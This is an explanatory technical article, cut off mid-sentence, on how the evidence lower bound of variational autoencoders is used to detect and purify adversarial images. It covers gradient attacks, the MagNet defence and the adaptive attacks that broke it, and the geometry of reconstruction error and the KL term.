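# Detecting and purifying adversarial inputs with the evidence lower bound of a generative model

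## Adversarial examples, variational autoencoders and the two parts of the ELBO

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gives a wrong output. A standard example is a photograph that people still recognise as a cat but an image classifier labels as something else. One family of defences adds a generative model, which learns what ordinary inputs look like and scores how well a new one fits. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), a widely used generative model, this score is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, explain the appeal of this approach, which is that a model of the data should be able either to flag a perturbed input as foreign or to find a nearby input that belongs. Flagging the input is called detection, and finding the nearby input and classifying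 it instead is called purification.

### The attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. For a natural input x, a distance measure d and a small number ε, a changed input x′ is an adversarial example if d(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. This assumes that a change this small never alters the true class. Papers differ on whether the classifier must have got x right, and on whether the attacker wants any wrong label or a particular one. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks, traces adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004 and the first effective gradient methods to 2013, when two groups found them independently.

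The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm. The infinity norm limits the change to each pixel value separately, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the summed squared changes, limits the total, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a change of Euclidean length 1.74. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers bound by a norm are a poor match for real ones, but they keep the set-up because a defence that fails here will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

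A gradient-based attack keeps the classifier's weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss that training lowered. The simplest one, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇Loss(x, y)), where y is the true label, ε is the size of the change to each pixel, and the gradient is taken with respect to the pixel values. The iterative version takes many smaller steps and, after each one, clips the result so that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Another attack, which *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) credits to Carlini, has no fixed limit and minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stays positive until the classifier errs. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on the single-step method alone, because it was not designed to be a strong attack.

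### What a VAE computes

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, assume that each input x is generated in two steps. First, a latent code z, a short vector of hidden causes, is drawn from a fixed distribution p(z) called the prior, usually a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. Then x is drawn from a second distribution, p(x|z), which depends on the code. The decoder is the neural network that turns a code into this second distribution. The encoder maps an input x to q(z|x), a distribution over the codes that x could have come from, usually a Gaussian with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The code can be much shorter than the input. Asperti and Trentin (2020), in *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders*, used codes of 64 coordinates for CIFAR-10, a standard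 set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each.

Ideally, the score would be log p(x), the log-likelihood of the input under the whole model. Computing it means averaging p(x|z) over all codes z, weighted by the prior, and that integral has no closed form. Estimating the average by sampling from the prior is also impractical, because p(x|z) is close to zero for most codes and nearly all the samples contribute almost nothing. The encoder is therefore used to propose codes for which p(x|z) is larger.

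*Deriving the bound.* *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) gets there in a few lines. Write E(…) for the average over codes drawn from q(z|x). Since log p(x) does not depend on z, averaging leaves it unchanged:

log p(x) = E( log p(x) )

For any code z, the definition of conditional probability gives p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z|x). Put that in, then multiply and divide by q(z|x) inside the logarithm and separate the two factors:

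log p(x) = E( log( p(x, z) / q(z|x) ) ) + E( log( q(z|x) / p(z|x) ) )

The second average is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two coincide. The first average is the ELBO. So

log p(x) = ELBO + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

and the ELBO can never exceed the log-likelihood. The gap between them measures how badly the encoder's proposal misses p(z|x), the true distribution of codes given this input.

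A low ELBO has two possible causes, which complicates its use for detecting adversarial inputs. The model may assign the input a low probability, or the encoder may have proposed the wrong codes for an input that has high probability under the model. The second is more of a risk with unusual inputs, because a single encoder network serves all inputs, with no separate fitting for each, and has had the least training on these. The gap between the ELBO and log p(x) would distinguish the two causes, but it can't be computed directly because it depends on p(z|x), which has the unknown p(x) in its denominator.

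*The two terms.* Because p(x, z) = p(z) · p(x|z), the ELBO splits again, this time into parts that a computer can evaluate:

ELBO = E( log p(x|z) ) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first part is the reconstruction term, the expected log-probability of the input given codes sampled from the encoder's distribution for that input, q(z|x). The second is the KL term, the divergence from q(z|x) to the prior. The gap in the previous formula is also a KL divergence, from q(z|x) to p(z|x), but "KL term" refers only to the divergence to the prior.

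With Gaussians both parts become school algebra. Let g(z) be the image the decoder produces from z, and let s² be the decoder's variance, the same for every pixel value. Then

log p(x|z) = −‖x − g(z)‖² / (2s²) + constant

where the constant depends only on s² and the number of pixel values. The distance ‖x − g(z)‖ is the reconstruction error. For black-and-white data Kingma and Welling use a Bernoulli decoder, which gives each pixel a probability of being on. The squared error then gives way to a cross-entropy, and there is no variance to choose.

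Two VAEs with identical reconstructions and identical KL terms can still have very different ELBOs if they use different values of the variance s². With s² = 1, a squared error of 3, about the squared length of the 8/255 change above, lowers the ELBO by 1.5 nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Asperti and Trentin show that the best-fitting variance equals the model's mean squared error, which in their CIFAR-10 runs fell to 0.0041 per pixel value. At that variance, the same error lowers the ELBO by about 366 nats.

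For the KL term, Kingma and Welling work out the averages of log q(z|x) and log p(z) under the encoder's Gaussian and subtract. The factors of 2π cancel, which leaves a sum over the coordinates of the code:

KL term = ½ Σ ( μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1 )

A latent coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the KL term, because its distribution matches the prior and carries no information about the input. Moving the mean to 2 adds 2 nats. Keeping the mean at 0 but narrowing σ to 0.1 adds 1.81 nats, so a precise code increases the KL term even when it is centred on the prior. An attack can change the mean and the spread in ways that have opposite effects on the KL term, which makes the total an ambiguous warning sign.

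The KL term can be computed exactly from one pass through the encoder. Estimating the reconstruction term requires drawing standard Gaussian noise u, decoding z = μ + σu, and measuring the error. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per input was enough during training with batches of about 100 inputs. A detector that scores a single image has no batch to average over, so it needs several draws, or it can skip the noise and decode μ. Writing z as μ + σu also makes the ELBO differentiable. Training relies on this, and an attacker can too, because the gradient with respect to the pixels is just as easy to compute.

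### Three different targets

In this literature, an "attack" can target a separately trained classifier, a classifier that reads the VAE's latent code, or the VAE itself. The two ELBO terms respond differently in each case, so applying results from one case to another requires justification.

When the classifier is trained separately, the VAE is an added defence. A standard attack, which ignores any defence, follows only the classifier's gradient. The attacker's objective does not include the encoder or decoder, so any change in the ELBO is a side effect. Reconstruction error often rises because the decoder has not learned to reproduce the attack's pattern, but the attack does not guarantee this rise.

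In *Adversarial examples for generative models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) freeze a trained VAE and train a classifier on the latent code its encoder produces. The classifier's only input is this code, so an attacker must move the code to change the label. The code need not move away from the prior, since the code for another class may be just as close to the centre. Kos and colleagues found that images decoded from the shifted codes were often poor, apparently because the classifier sometimes gives confident wrong labels to codes far from those of any training data.

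An attack on a VAE doesn't need a classifier. Kos and colleagues imagine two people who save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes instead of pictures. The attacker plants a kitten photograph on a web page, the sender encodes it and sends the code, and the receiver's decoder produces a request to wire money. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) describes the latent-space attack, the most effective version known at the time. It searches for a small change to the kitten image that brings the encoder's distribution close to its distribution for the target image, with a penalty on the size of the change. An alternative attack searches for a change that makes the reconstruction resemble the target.

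If the latent-space attack succeeds perfectly, the encoder gives the altered kitten image the same distribution as the target image. The KL term is then also the same, and its value is unremarkable if the target is an ordinary picture. The reconstruction error, however, is now the distance between a kitten and an image of something else. A detector that used only the KL term would miss this attack, but the reconstruction error should make it easy to detect.

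Attacks can also target the score itself. Condessa and Kolter distinguish out-of-distribution attacks, which perturb a genuine input to make its likelihood as low as possible, from into-distribution attacks, which raise the likelihood of a foreign input until it passes for a genuine one. An attacker trying to get past a detector needs the second kind, because the first only causes genuine inputs to be rejected.

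This is a concern for anyone who wants to use a VAE as a defence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, points out that purifiers use generative models similar to the ones these attacks fool, and so cautions against naively favouring generative defences.

### Rejecting, repairing and keeping score

MagNet, an early autoencoder-based defence by Meng and Chen, includes both a detector and a purifier. It assumes that natural inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface called the data manifold. The detector estimates how far an input is from the manifold and rejects the input if the distance is too great. The purifier, which Meng and Chen call a reformer, runs the input through an autoencoder to try to pull it back towards the manifold, then passes the output to the classifier. The detector is meant to deal with inputs far from the manifold, and the reformer with those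 near it.

Detection and purification fail in different ways. When a detector rejects an input, the classifier makes no prediction (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019), so the typical harm to an honest user is getting no label. A purifier always lets the classifier return a label, but it can smooth away the detail that made a clean image recognisable, and the user then gets a wrong label with no warning.

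A detector based on the ELBO rejects inputs that score below a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it rejects, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it rejects. A defender typically chooses the false positive rate and accepts the detection rate that results. For a false positive rate of 5%, the defender scores a set of clean images and sets the threshold at the value that 5% of them fall below. When attacks are rare, most of the inputs rejected at this threshold can be clean. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector catches 90% of those, then out of 100,000 inputs it rejects 90 adversarial examples and 4,995 clean images.

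A threshold that flags more adversarial examples also tends to flag more clean inputs. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which Carlini and colleagues recommend for any defence that rejects inputs. The area under the curve, the AUROC, summarises it in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean input, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

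A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless when few false positives are allowed. If 5% of clean images score worse than every adversarial example and the other 95% score better than all of them, the AUROC is 0.95. But with a false-positive limit of 1%, the detector would catch no attacks, because every image below the threshold would be clean.

The natural measure for a purifier is robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A better attack can only lower this figure, so every published value is an upper bound on the true one. Accuracy on clean inputs should be reported too, since purification also changes those inputs.

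### What the attacker knows

In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained weights.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, grades an attacker's knowledge of the classifier separately from their knowledge of the detector, which it rates as zero, limited or perfect. An attack can therefore be white-box towards the classifier even if the attacker doesn't know the detector exists, as in the standard attack. Papers use these labels differently. Meng and Chen's "black-box" attacker knows the classifier and all its parameters, and lacks only the parameters of the defence. In their grey-box setting, the defender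 trains several autoencoders and picks one at random for each run, so the attacker has to fool them all.

An adaptive attack is designed against the complete defence. An attacker facing an ELBO detector must make the classifier err and keep the score on the accepted side of the threshold, both within the same budget. An attacker facing a purifier can attack the purifier and classifier as a single model. NIST's definition of a white-box attack includes adaptive attacks, but many papers use the term more narrowly, and only the description of the experiment shows which meaning applies.

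Carlini and colleagues consider surviving an attacker who does not know about the defence a bare minimum, which gives no evidence about how the defence will fare against the next attack. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in an earlier paper only to show that some defences failed even then. They now regret not having said this explicitly, and ask others to stop citing the paper as support for that threat model.

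A defender may still keep a secret if, like a cryptographic key, it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh random noise used to sample a latent code qualifies, as long as the attacker is allowed to know the noise's distribution. A fixed threshold does not, because anyone who can submit images and see which ones the detector rejects can estimate it.

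## Reconstruction error: why perturbations tend to raise it, and when they do not

Reconstruction error reveals an attack only if the autoencoder fails to reproduce the attacker's change to the input. How much it reproduces depends on the change's direction as well as its size. This can be calculated exactly for a linear autoencoder, and the same calculation is roughly right for real ones.

### A linear autoencoder

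For example, an autoencoder might take greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the handwritten digits in the MNIST data set. Each image x has 784 values between 0 and 1. The encoder applies a projection P onto a flat subspace of 50 dimensions, and the decoder returns the projected point as an image, so the reconstruction of x is Px. The residual r = x − Px is the part of x that the autoencoder does not reproduce. It is perpendicular to the subspace, and its squared length is the squared reconstruction error.

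When an attacker adds a change δ, the residual becomes r + (δ − Pδ), and the squared error becomes

‖r‖² + 2 r·δ + ‖δ − Pδ‖²

The last term measures the part of the change that lies outside the subspace. The middle (cross) term is positive if the change points along the existing residual and negative if it points against it.

Suppose δ moves each of the 784 pixels by 0.1, up or down at random. Its squared length is 784 × 0.1² = 7.84. Because the signs are random, on average 50/784 of the squared length lies inside the 50-dimensional subspace, and the autoencoder copies that part. The other 734/784 adds about 7.34 to the expected squared error, since the cross term averages zero. If the mean squared error on clean digits is 0.01 per pixel, or 7.84 in total, the perturbation nearly doubles the expected error.

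A change that lies inside the subspace does not alter the reconstruction error, however large the change is, because the reconstruction shifts by the same amount as the input.

Colour photographs give a weaker signal even for random changes. On a 32-by-32 colour image, the 8/255 change has a squared length of about 3. With the same mean squared error of 0.01 for each of the 3,072 values, the clean error is about 31. If the autoencoder reproduces none of the perturbation, its error therefore rises by only a tenth. The errors of clean photographs can differ by more than that, since foliage is harder to reconstruct than sky.

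The cross term can also help the attacker by lowering the error. Suppose the autoencoder misses each of the 3,072 values by exactly 0.1, and the attacker moves each value 8/255 towards its reconstruction. That change is perpendicular to the subspace, so the reconstruction does not change. Each gap shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.069, and the squared error falls from 31 to about 14.5. Standard attacks are not designed to reduce this error, but their directions are not random either.

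Yang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense* (2021), measured all these lengths on a 203-class subset of the ImageNet photograph dataset. Their autoencoder has an unusual training objective, described further on, but the geometry is the same. On their pixel scale, the average perturbation had length 39.1 and the residual changed by 41.0, so the autoencoder copied very little of the attack. But the average length of the residual rose from 128.0 to just 131.2, with a standard deviation of about 36 between images. If the lengths were Gaussian, a detector using them would have an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing.

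Their averages and standard deviations also imply that the squared length of the residual rose by about 700, although the change to the residual had a squared length of about 1,680. The cross term must have cancelled more than half of the expected rise, even though the attacker did not try to make this happen.

### The off-manifold conjecture

A nonlinear autoencoder replaces the flat subspace with a curved surface that approximates the data manifold. Meng and Chen built MagNet on the conjecture that adversarial examples lie off the manifold with high probability. The linear example gives this some support, because a direction chosen without regard to the data is 94% outside the subspace. Training data also constrain a classifier almost only on and near the manifold, so a gradient attack should find errors a short distance away from it.

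The conjecture is still in use. *ZeroPur* (2024), a purification method, assumes that attacks push images well off the manifold and tries to push them back. Reconstruction error is also still used as a target for purifiers. *PurSAMERE* (2026), for example, minimises its expected value.

Meng and Chen count an input as adversarial only if the natural process behind the data would not produce it, so part of the conjecture is true by definition in their paper. They treat misclassified natural inputs as ordinary test errors. This distinction is reasonable, but an attacker who finds a natural-looking input that the classifier gets wrong has still succeeded.

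The distance to such errors can be calculated for a sphere in many dimensions, the setting of *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018). Suppose the manifold is a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and a classifier errs on one millionth of its surface. The errors are farthest from the rest of the sphere if they form a single round cap. Each coordinate of a random point is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√500, and a one-in-a-million tail begins about 4.75 standard deviations out. A typical point is therefore only about 0.21 away from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Both the point and the error lie exactly on the manifold, so even a perfect model of it gives a reconstruction error of zero for each.

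The effect depends heavily on dimension. On a sphere in 50 dimensions, the same cap is about three times as far away. The calculation proves that on-manifold errors can be nearby even when the on-manifold error rate is tiny, but it does not establish whether image manifolds have enough dimensions for this to matter for perturbations of up to 8/255.

An attacker can also deliberately stay on the manifold by searching over latent codes near that of the original image, rather than over pixels, and decoding each candidate until the classifier errs. The decoder can generate the resulting image, so the autoencoder should reproduce it well. *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists several groups that study adversarial training on manifolds, including Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019). Staying on the manifold leaves the attacker fewer directions in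 which to change the image, so the change may have to be larger.

The most important objection in practice is that the learned surface can differ badly from the true one. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*, show that a VAE can learn noise as if it were signal. They generated points along a figure-of-eight curve, which needs one latent dimension, embedded the curve in five dimensions and added noise. A model with two latent dimensions achieved a higher, and therefore better, ELBO than the true model with one (0.26 against 0.13). The extra dimension lets the encoder use simpler distributions, and the model uses it partly to reproduce noise.

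A VAE that reproduces noise also reproduces perturbations. In the linear example, widening the subspace from 50 to 500 dimensions cuts the expected rise in error from 7.34 to 2.84, and at 784 dimensions the error does not rise at all. Yacoby and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional toy model in which projecting an attacked point onto the learned surface barely moves it, but they did not test it on images. The defender faces an awkward choice of width, because a wider code lowers the error on clean images but lets more of the attack through. Choosing the width with the best ELBO doesn't solve this, since on these data that width is the wrong one.

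### When an attack must raise the error

Yang, Xu and colleagues prove that some attacks must cause a large reconstruction error. Their lemma relies on a link between the classifier and the decoder, and doesn't assume that the attack leaves the manifold.

Let e(x) be the latent code of an image x, g(z) the image decoded from a code z, and h(z) the label that a classifier assigns to the code. Let T(x) be the label a person would give. The lemma needs two conditions:

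- People give the same label to every image within distance τ of the clean image x.
- For every code z, h(z) = T(g(z)). The classifier's label for a code is always the label a person would give to the decoded picture.

Let κ ≤ τ bound the reconstruction error on the clean image x. Suppose the classifier mislabels an attacked image x′ = x + δ, where δ has size at most (τ − κ)/2. By the lemma, the reconstruction error of x′ exceeds (τ + κ)/2, and therefore exceeds κ.

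The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Call the reconstruction of the attacked image x̂ = g(e(x′)). By the second condition, a person looking at x̂ would agree with the classifier's wrong label. By the first, nobody would give that label to any image within τ of x, so x̂ must be more than τ away from x. The distance from x to x̂ is at most the distance from x to x′ plus the distance from x′ to x̂:

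τ < ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ + ‖x̂ − x′‖

The first distance on the right is at most (τ − κ)/2. The second, which is the reconstruction error, must therefore exceed τ − (τ − κ)/2 = (τ + κ)/2.

With τ = 0.3 and κ = 0.1, a successful attack of size at most 0.1 raises the reconstruction error above 0.2, at least twice that of the clean image. With a poorer autoencoder, the lemma covers only smaller attacks and guarantees a smaller gap between the clean and attacked errors. With κ = 0.25, it covers attacks only up to size 0.025 and guarantees an error above 0.275, which is hard to tell from a clean error of 0.25.

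The value 0.3 is realistic for MNIST in the infinity norm. Yang, Xu and colleagues cite a limit of 85/255, or 0.33, for changes that leave a digit's label intact. But in that norm, an error above 0.2 means only that at least one pixel is off by more than 0.2. One such pixel can add as little as 0.04 to the squared error, compared with the clean total of 7.84 in the linear example. This version of the lemma therefore gives no useful guarantee for a detector that sums squared errors. Such a detector requires the lemma in the Euclidean norm, with τ and κ measured in that norm.

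The proof depends mainly on the second condition, which a separately trained classifier need not satisfy. Suppose an attack makes such a classifier label an image of a 7 as a 2. The encoder's output may barely change, in which case the VAE still reconstructs a good 7 close to the attacked image, and the error stays low. This does not contradict the proof, because the decoded image and the classifier's label were never linked. Giving the decoder the predicted label as an extra input can link them.

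Yang, Xu and colleagues trained a VAE together with a classifier that reads its latent code, and compared it with a plain autoencoder plus classifier. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothes) and SVHN (photos of house numbers), attacks on the classifier made the joint model's reconstructions abnormal. If the classifier's wrong answer was 2, the reconstruction tended to look like a 2. The plain autoencoder's reconstructions stayed normal under attack. This is good evidence that the link between classifier and reconstruction matters, and it suggests that adding an autoencoder to an existing classifier may not reveal attacks.

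The shift in the ELBO was less obvious on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, even with the joint model. Yang, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of backgrounds.

### MagNet

MagNet is a defence added to an existing classifier without changing it. It trains only on clean images, which Meng and Chen considered its main advantage over detectors that had to learn from examples of particular attacks.

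Meng and Chen's error detector uses reconstruction error to estimate an image's distance from the manifold. For MNIST, they used two autoencoders, measuring the error of one by summed absolute differences and the other by Euclidean distance, and allowed each to reject at most 0.1% of the clean validation images. For CIFAR-10, they used summed absolute differences and allowed at most 0.5%.

They found that this detector became less effective when the attack left only a small reconstruction error, so for CIFAR-10 they added another that classifies both the image and its reconstruction and compares the two sets of class probabilities. Reconstructing a clean image should hardly change the prediction, but reconstructing an attacked one may remove enough of the perturbation to change it, even if the picture looks much the same.

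MagNet measures how much the classifier's predictions change between an image and its reconstruction with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each set of probabilities from their midpoint. It is zero for identical predictions and at most ln 2, about 0.69. Classifiers tend to put nearly all the probability on one class for both images, which hides smaller differences. Meng and Chen therefore divided the classifier's raw scores by a "temperature" of 10 or 40 before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 10 worked better on attacks that barely crossed the decision boundary, and 40 worked better on attacks that went far past it.

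For CIFAR-10, the detectors and the reformer all used tiny convolutional networks without pooling. Their internal representation had as many values as the image, so they did not compress it the way a projection onto 50 dimensions does. Training on noisy images with clean ones as the target discouraged plain copying.

MagNet appeared to work well against attackers who did not know about it. Meng and Chen counted an adversarial example as handled if MagNet either rejected it or labelled it correctly. On MNIST the defence handled over 99% of examples from nine of ten attacks and 92.0% from the tenth, which changed as few pixels as possible. On CIFAR-10 it handled between 76.3% and 100%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

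Some of those attacks were weak. The weakest changed each MNIST pixel by 0.005, and the undefended classifier still got 96.8% right. Carlini's attack was a more serious test because it reduced the undefended classifiers' accuracy to 0%. Its confidence setting controls how far the wrong label must outscore the others, and raising it makes the perturbation larger. On CIFAR-10, MagNet's reformer handled low-confidence attacks and its detectors handled high-confidence ones. Performance dipped at intermediate confidence, where some perturbations were too large to repair but too small to detect, though MagNet still handled over 80% of the attacks.

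Meng and Chen reported that MagNet failed once the attacker knew its parameters. Carlini's attack, aimed at the reformer and classifier together, fooled the reformer every time. They responded by choosing the autoencoder at random, as described earlier, and tested this with eight reformers. When an attack was built against one reformer, accuracy stayed above 90% if MagNet used a different one, and was 80% to 82% if MagNet chose at random.

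The lower figure is mostly due to the one time in eight that the random choice hits the reformer the attacker prepared for. Accuracy is then about zero, and seven-eighths of 92.5% is about 81%. Meng and Chen did not test an attack built to fool all eight reformers at once, and they had removed the detectors for this experiment.

Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, broke the full defence, including its detectors, in the grey-box setting for which Meng and Chen had designed it. Their attacks succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. They needed moderately larger perturbations than attacks on the undefended classifier. The average Euclidean length rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

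Those lengths help explain how error detectors behave on photographs. A perturbation of length 0.45 has a squared length of 0.2, which is less than 1% of the clean error of 31 in the linear example. MagNet's high-capacity autoencoder may well reconstruct clean images much more closely, but then it can also copy more of the perturbation.

An attacker can get past MagNet without knowing it is there. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the undefended classifier with a method that penalizes the sum of absolute pixel changes. At each step, the method sets small changes to zero and shrinks large ones, which concentrates the attack on the pixels that most affect the classifier. About 90% of the resulting examples got past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. For Carlini's attack, which lacks the penalty, the figures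 were 10% and 52%.

The 52% is surprising because Meng and Chen had reported that MagNet handled over 80% of such attacks. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy and could not reproduce the original results. Regardless of this discrepancy, the good scores of 2017 depended on which standard attacks Meng and Chen tried, and they did not hold up against attacks using a different norm.

### Scoring the change of prediction

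Any detector that compares the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction, as MagNet does, has an advantage over one that relies on pixel error. An attack can change the pixels very little, but to succeed it has to change the prediction. If reconstruction undoes the attack, the prediction changes back, which is a large signal even when the pixel error has changed by less than 1%.

Vacanti and Van Looveren trained the autoencoder for this purpose alone. Their loss function is the KL divergence between the classifier's predictions for an image and for its reconstruction, with the classifier's weights frozen. The loss contains no pixel error, so the reconstruction may look quite different from the input. The hope is that a perturbation tuned to the classifier's decision boundary near the original image will have no effect near the reconstruction. The open-source library Alibi Detect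 includes the method and demonstrates it in the example *Adversarial AE detection and correction on CIFAR-10*.

The same divergence is the score. In the example, a threshold of 2.67 rejects 5% of clean test images. When the classifier is certain of the input's label, the score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that label after reconstruction, so a score of 2.67 means the probability has fallen from 100% to about 7%. For images that score above the threshold, the system uses the reconstruction's label instead.

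The classifier in the example gets 93% of clean images right. Carlini and Wagner's attack and another called SLIDE brought its accuracy down to almost zero, and reconstructing the attacked images restored it to 80% and 82%, respectively. Detection worked less well than reconstruction. On a mixture of 1,600 clean images and 400 images under Carlini and Wagner's attack, the complete system raised accuracy from 73.8% to 82.1%, a net gain of 165 images. If the detector had flagged all 400 attacked images, reconstruction would have rescued about 320 of them. At a 5% false positive rate, it can have spoiled at most about 80 clean images, so many attacked images must have scored below the detection threshold.

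Neither attack was designed to account for the autoencoder. If an attack survives reconstruction, the classifier gives the same wrong label before and after, so a detector that compares the two labels misses it. A clean image can also trigger a false alarm if its reconstruction loses a detail the classifier needs.

An early version in the same library is named after the VAE it uses, but by default it isn't trained on the ELBO. The library's example *Adversarial VAE detection on MNIST* gives the ELBO a weight of zero in training, which is the default according to the documentation, *Variational Auto-Encoder Adversarial Detector*. The training loss and the detection score are again both the divergence between the classifier's predictions. The detector keeps only the VAE's architecture and its random sampling of latent codes. The example separates five digits from their five attacked copies,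 which shows that the code runs but is not evidence that the ELBO detects adversarial inputs.

### Reading the residual instead of measuring it

Reconstruction error measures only the length of the residual. In the ImageNet measurements above, that length barely changed even though almost all of the attack ended up in the residual. A detector that uses the residual's pattern has more information.

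Yang, Zhou and colleagues trained a VAE to reconstruct images together with a classifier trained to predict the class from the residual alone, which is the image minus its reconstruction. The VAE therefore learns to reproduce backgrounds, lighting and other features that many classes share. The details that identify the class, such as a dog's ears and nose, stay in the residual, so the reconstruction error is large by design even for clean images.

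An attack on a classifier has to change the evidence the classifier uses, and most of that evidence is now in the residual. The reconstructions of clean and attacked ImageNet images had an average cosine similarity of 0.9997, where 1 means the same direction, while the residuals had an average of 0.946.

They then applied three existing detectors to the residual instead of the image. One of these, kernel density, measures how close an input's features inside a neural network lie to those of clean training images. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC rose from 0.946 to 0.993 against an iterative attack with a budget of 8/255, but only from 0.857 to 0.897 against the single-step attack. On the ImageNet subset, the largest gain was against the single-step attack, from 0.703 to 0.996, while another detector, which estimates the local dimension of the data, improved only from 0.874 to 0.892 against a Euclidean-norm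 attack.

Part of the gain may come from using a different classifier, since the comparison changed both the network and the input. The original detectors took their features from a classifier trained on whole images, and the new ones took theirs from the classifier trained alongside the VAE. The iterative attacks ran for only five steps and targeted the classifier, without trying to make the residual look normal.

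## The KL term: how attacks move latent codes, and why the divergence can rise, fall or stay the same

An attack that barely changes the reconstruction error may still move the latent code a long way. The KL term depends only on the encoder's output and measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior, so it can stay the same or fall even after such a move.

### How a small change to an image moves its code

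An encoder is far more sensitive to some changes in its input than to others. Suppose that, for a particular MNIST digit, a change in one direction moves the mean of the encoder's distribution by 20 times the length of the change, while a change in another direction moves it by half the length. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1 then moves the mean by 2 if it is in the first direction and by 0.05 if it is in the second. Spread evenly over the image's 784 pixels, a perturbation of that length changes each pixel by less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

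Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, show how to calculate the sensitive directions. Let A be the matrix of derivatives of the mean μ with respect to the pixels, and B the same matrix for the standard deviation σ. Since a sampled code is μ + σu, where u is the random noise, a small perturbation δ moves it by Aδ + u(Bδ), with u multiplying each coordinate separately. Averaging the squared length of this move over the noise removes the cross term, because u has mean 0, and leaves

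‖Aδ‖² + ‖Bδ‖² = δᵀGδ, where G = AᵀA + BᵀB

The matrix G is called the pullback metric because it pulls distances in the latent space back to the space of images. Its eigenvalues are the squares of the stretch factors, here 400 and 0.25 if the spread σ stays constant. Among all small perturbations of a given Euclidean length, the one along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue moves the code farthest. An attacker can therefore compute this direction without an iterative search. The result is exact only for tiny perturbations, because the derivatives change as the image changes.

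Khan and Storkey tested this on standard VAEs for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. One step along the dominant eigenvector barely changed how the images looked but visibly changed their reconstructions. The direction of a perturbation matters more than its size. When Kos and colleagues added random noise of the same magnitude as their attacks to MNIST digits, the reconstructions did not change significantly.

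Small changes in most pixel-space directions barely affect the latent code. With 50 latent coordinates, A and B have 50 rows each, so G has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. In the remaining directions, at least 684 of the 784, a small change leaves μ, σ and therefore the KL term almost unchanged. A standard attack on a separately trained classifier isn't designed to avoid these directions, so the KL term can stay flat because the attack barely moves the code.

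### What the KL term registers

When an attack moves the code, the change in the KL term depends on where the code ends up. Suppose the encoder gives a clean image μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 in one latent coordinate. The KL term for that coordinate is the sum of ½μ², which comes from the mean, and ½(σ² − ln σ² − 1), which comes from the spread.

| Encoder's output | Part from the mean | Part from the spread | KL term (nats) |
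|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: μ = 1, σ = 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.81 | 2.31 |
| Attacked: μ = 3, σ = 0.1 | 4.50 | 1.81 | 6.31 |
| Attacked: μ = −1, σ = 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.81 | 2.31 |
| Attacked: μ = 1.5, σ = 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.32 | 1.44 |

Moving the mean from 1 to 3 or from 1 to −1 shifts it by 20 of the encoder's standard deviations. In both cases, the KL divergence from the clean image's distribution to the attacked image's is 2² / (2 × 0.1²) = 200 nats, so the two distributions barely overlap. But the KL term rises by only 4 nats for the move to 3 and doesn't change for the move to −1. A defender can't use the 200-nat divergence, because computing it requires the clean image.

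In general, if the mean moves by a vector Δ and the spread stays the same, the KL term changes by
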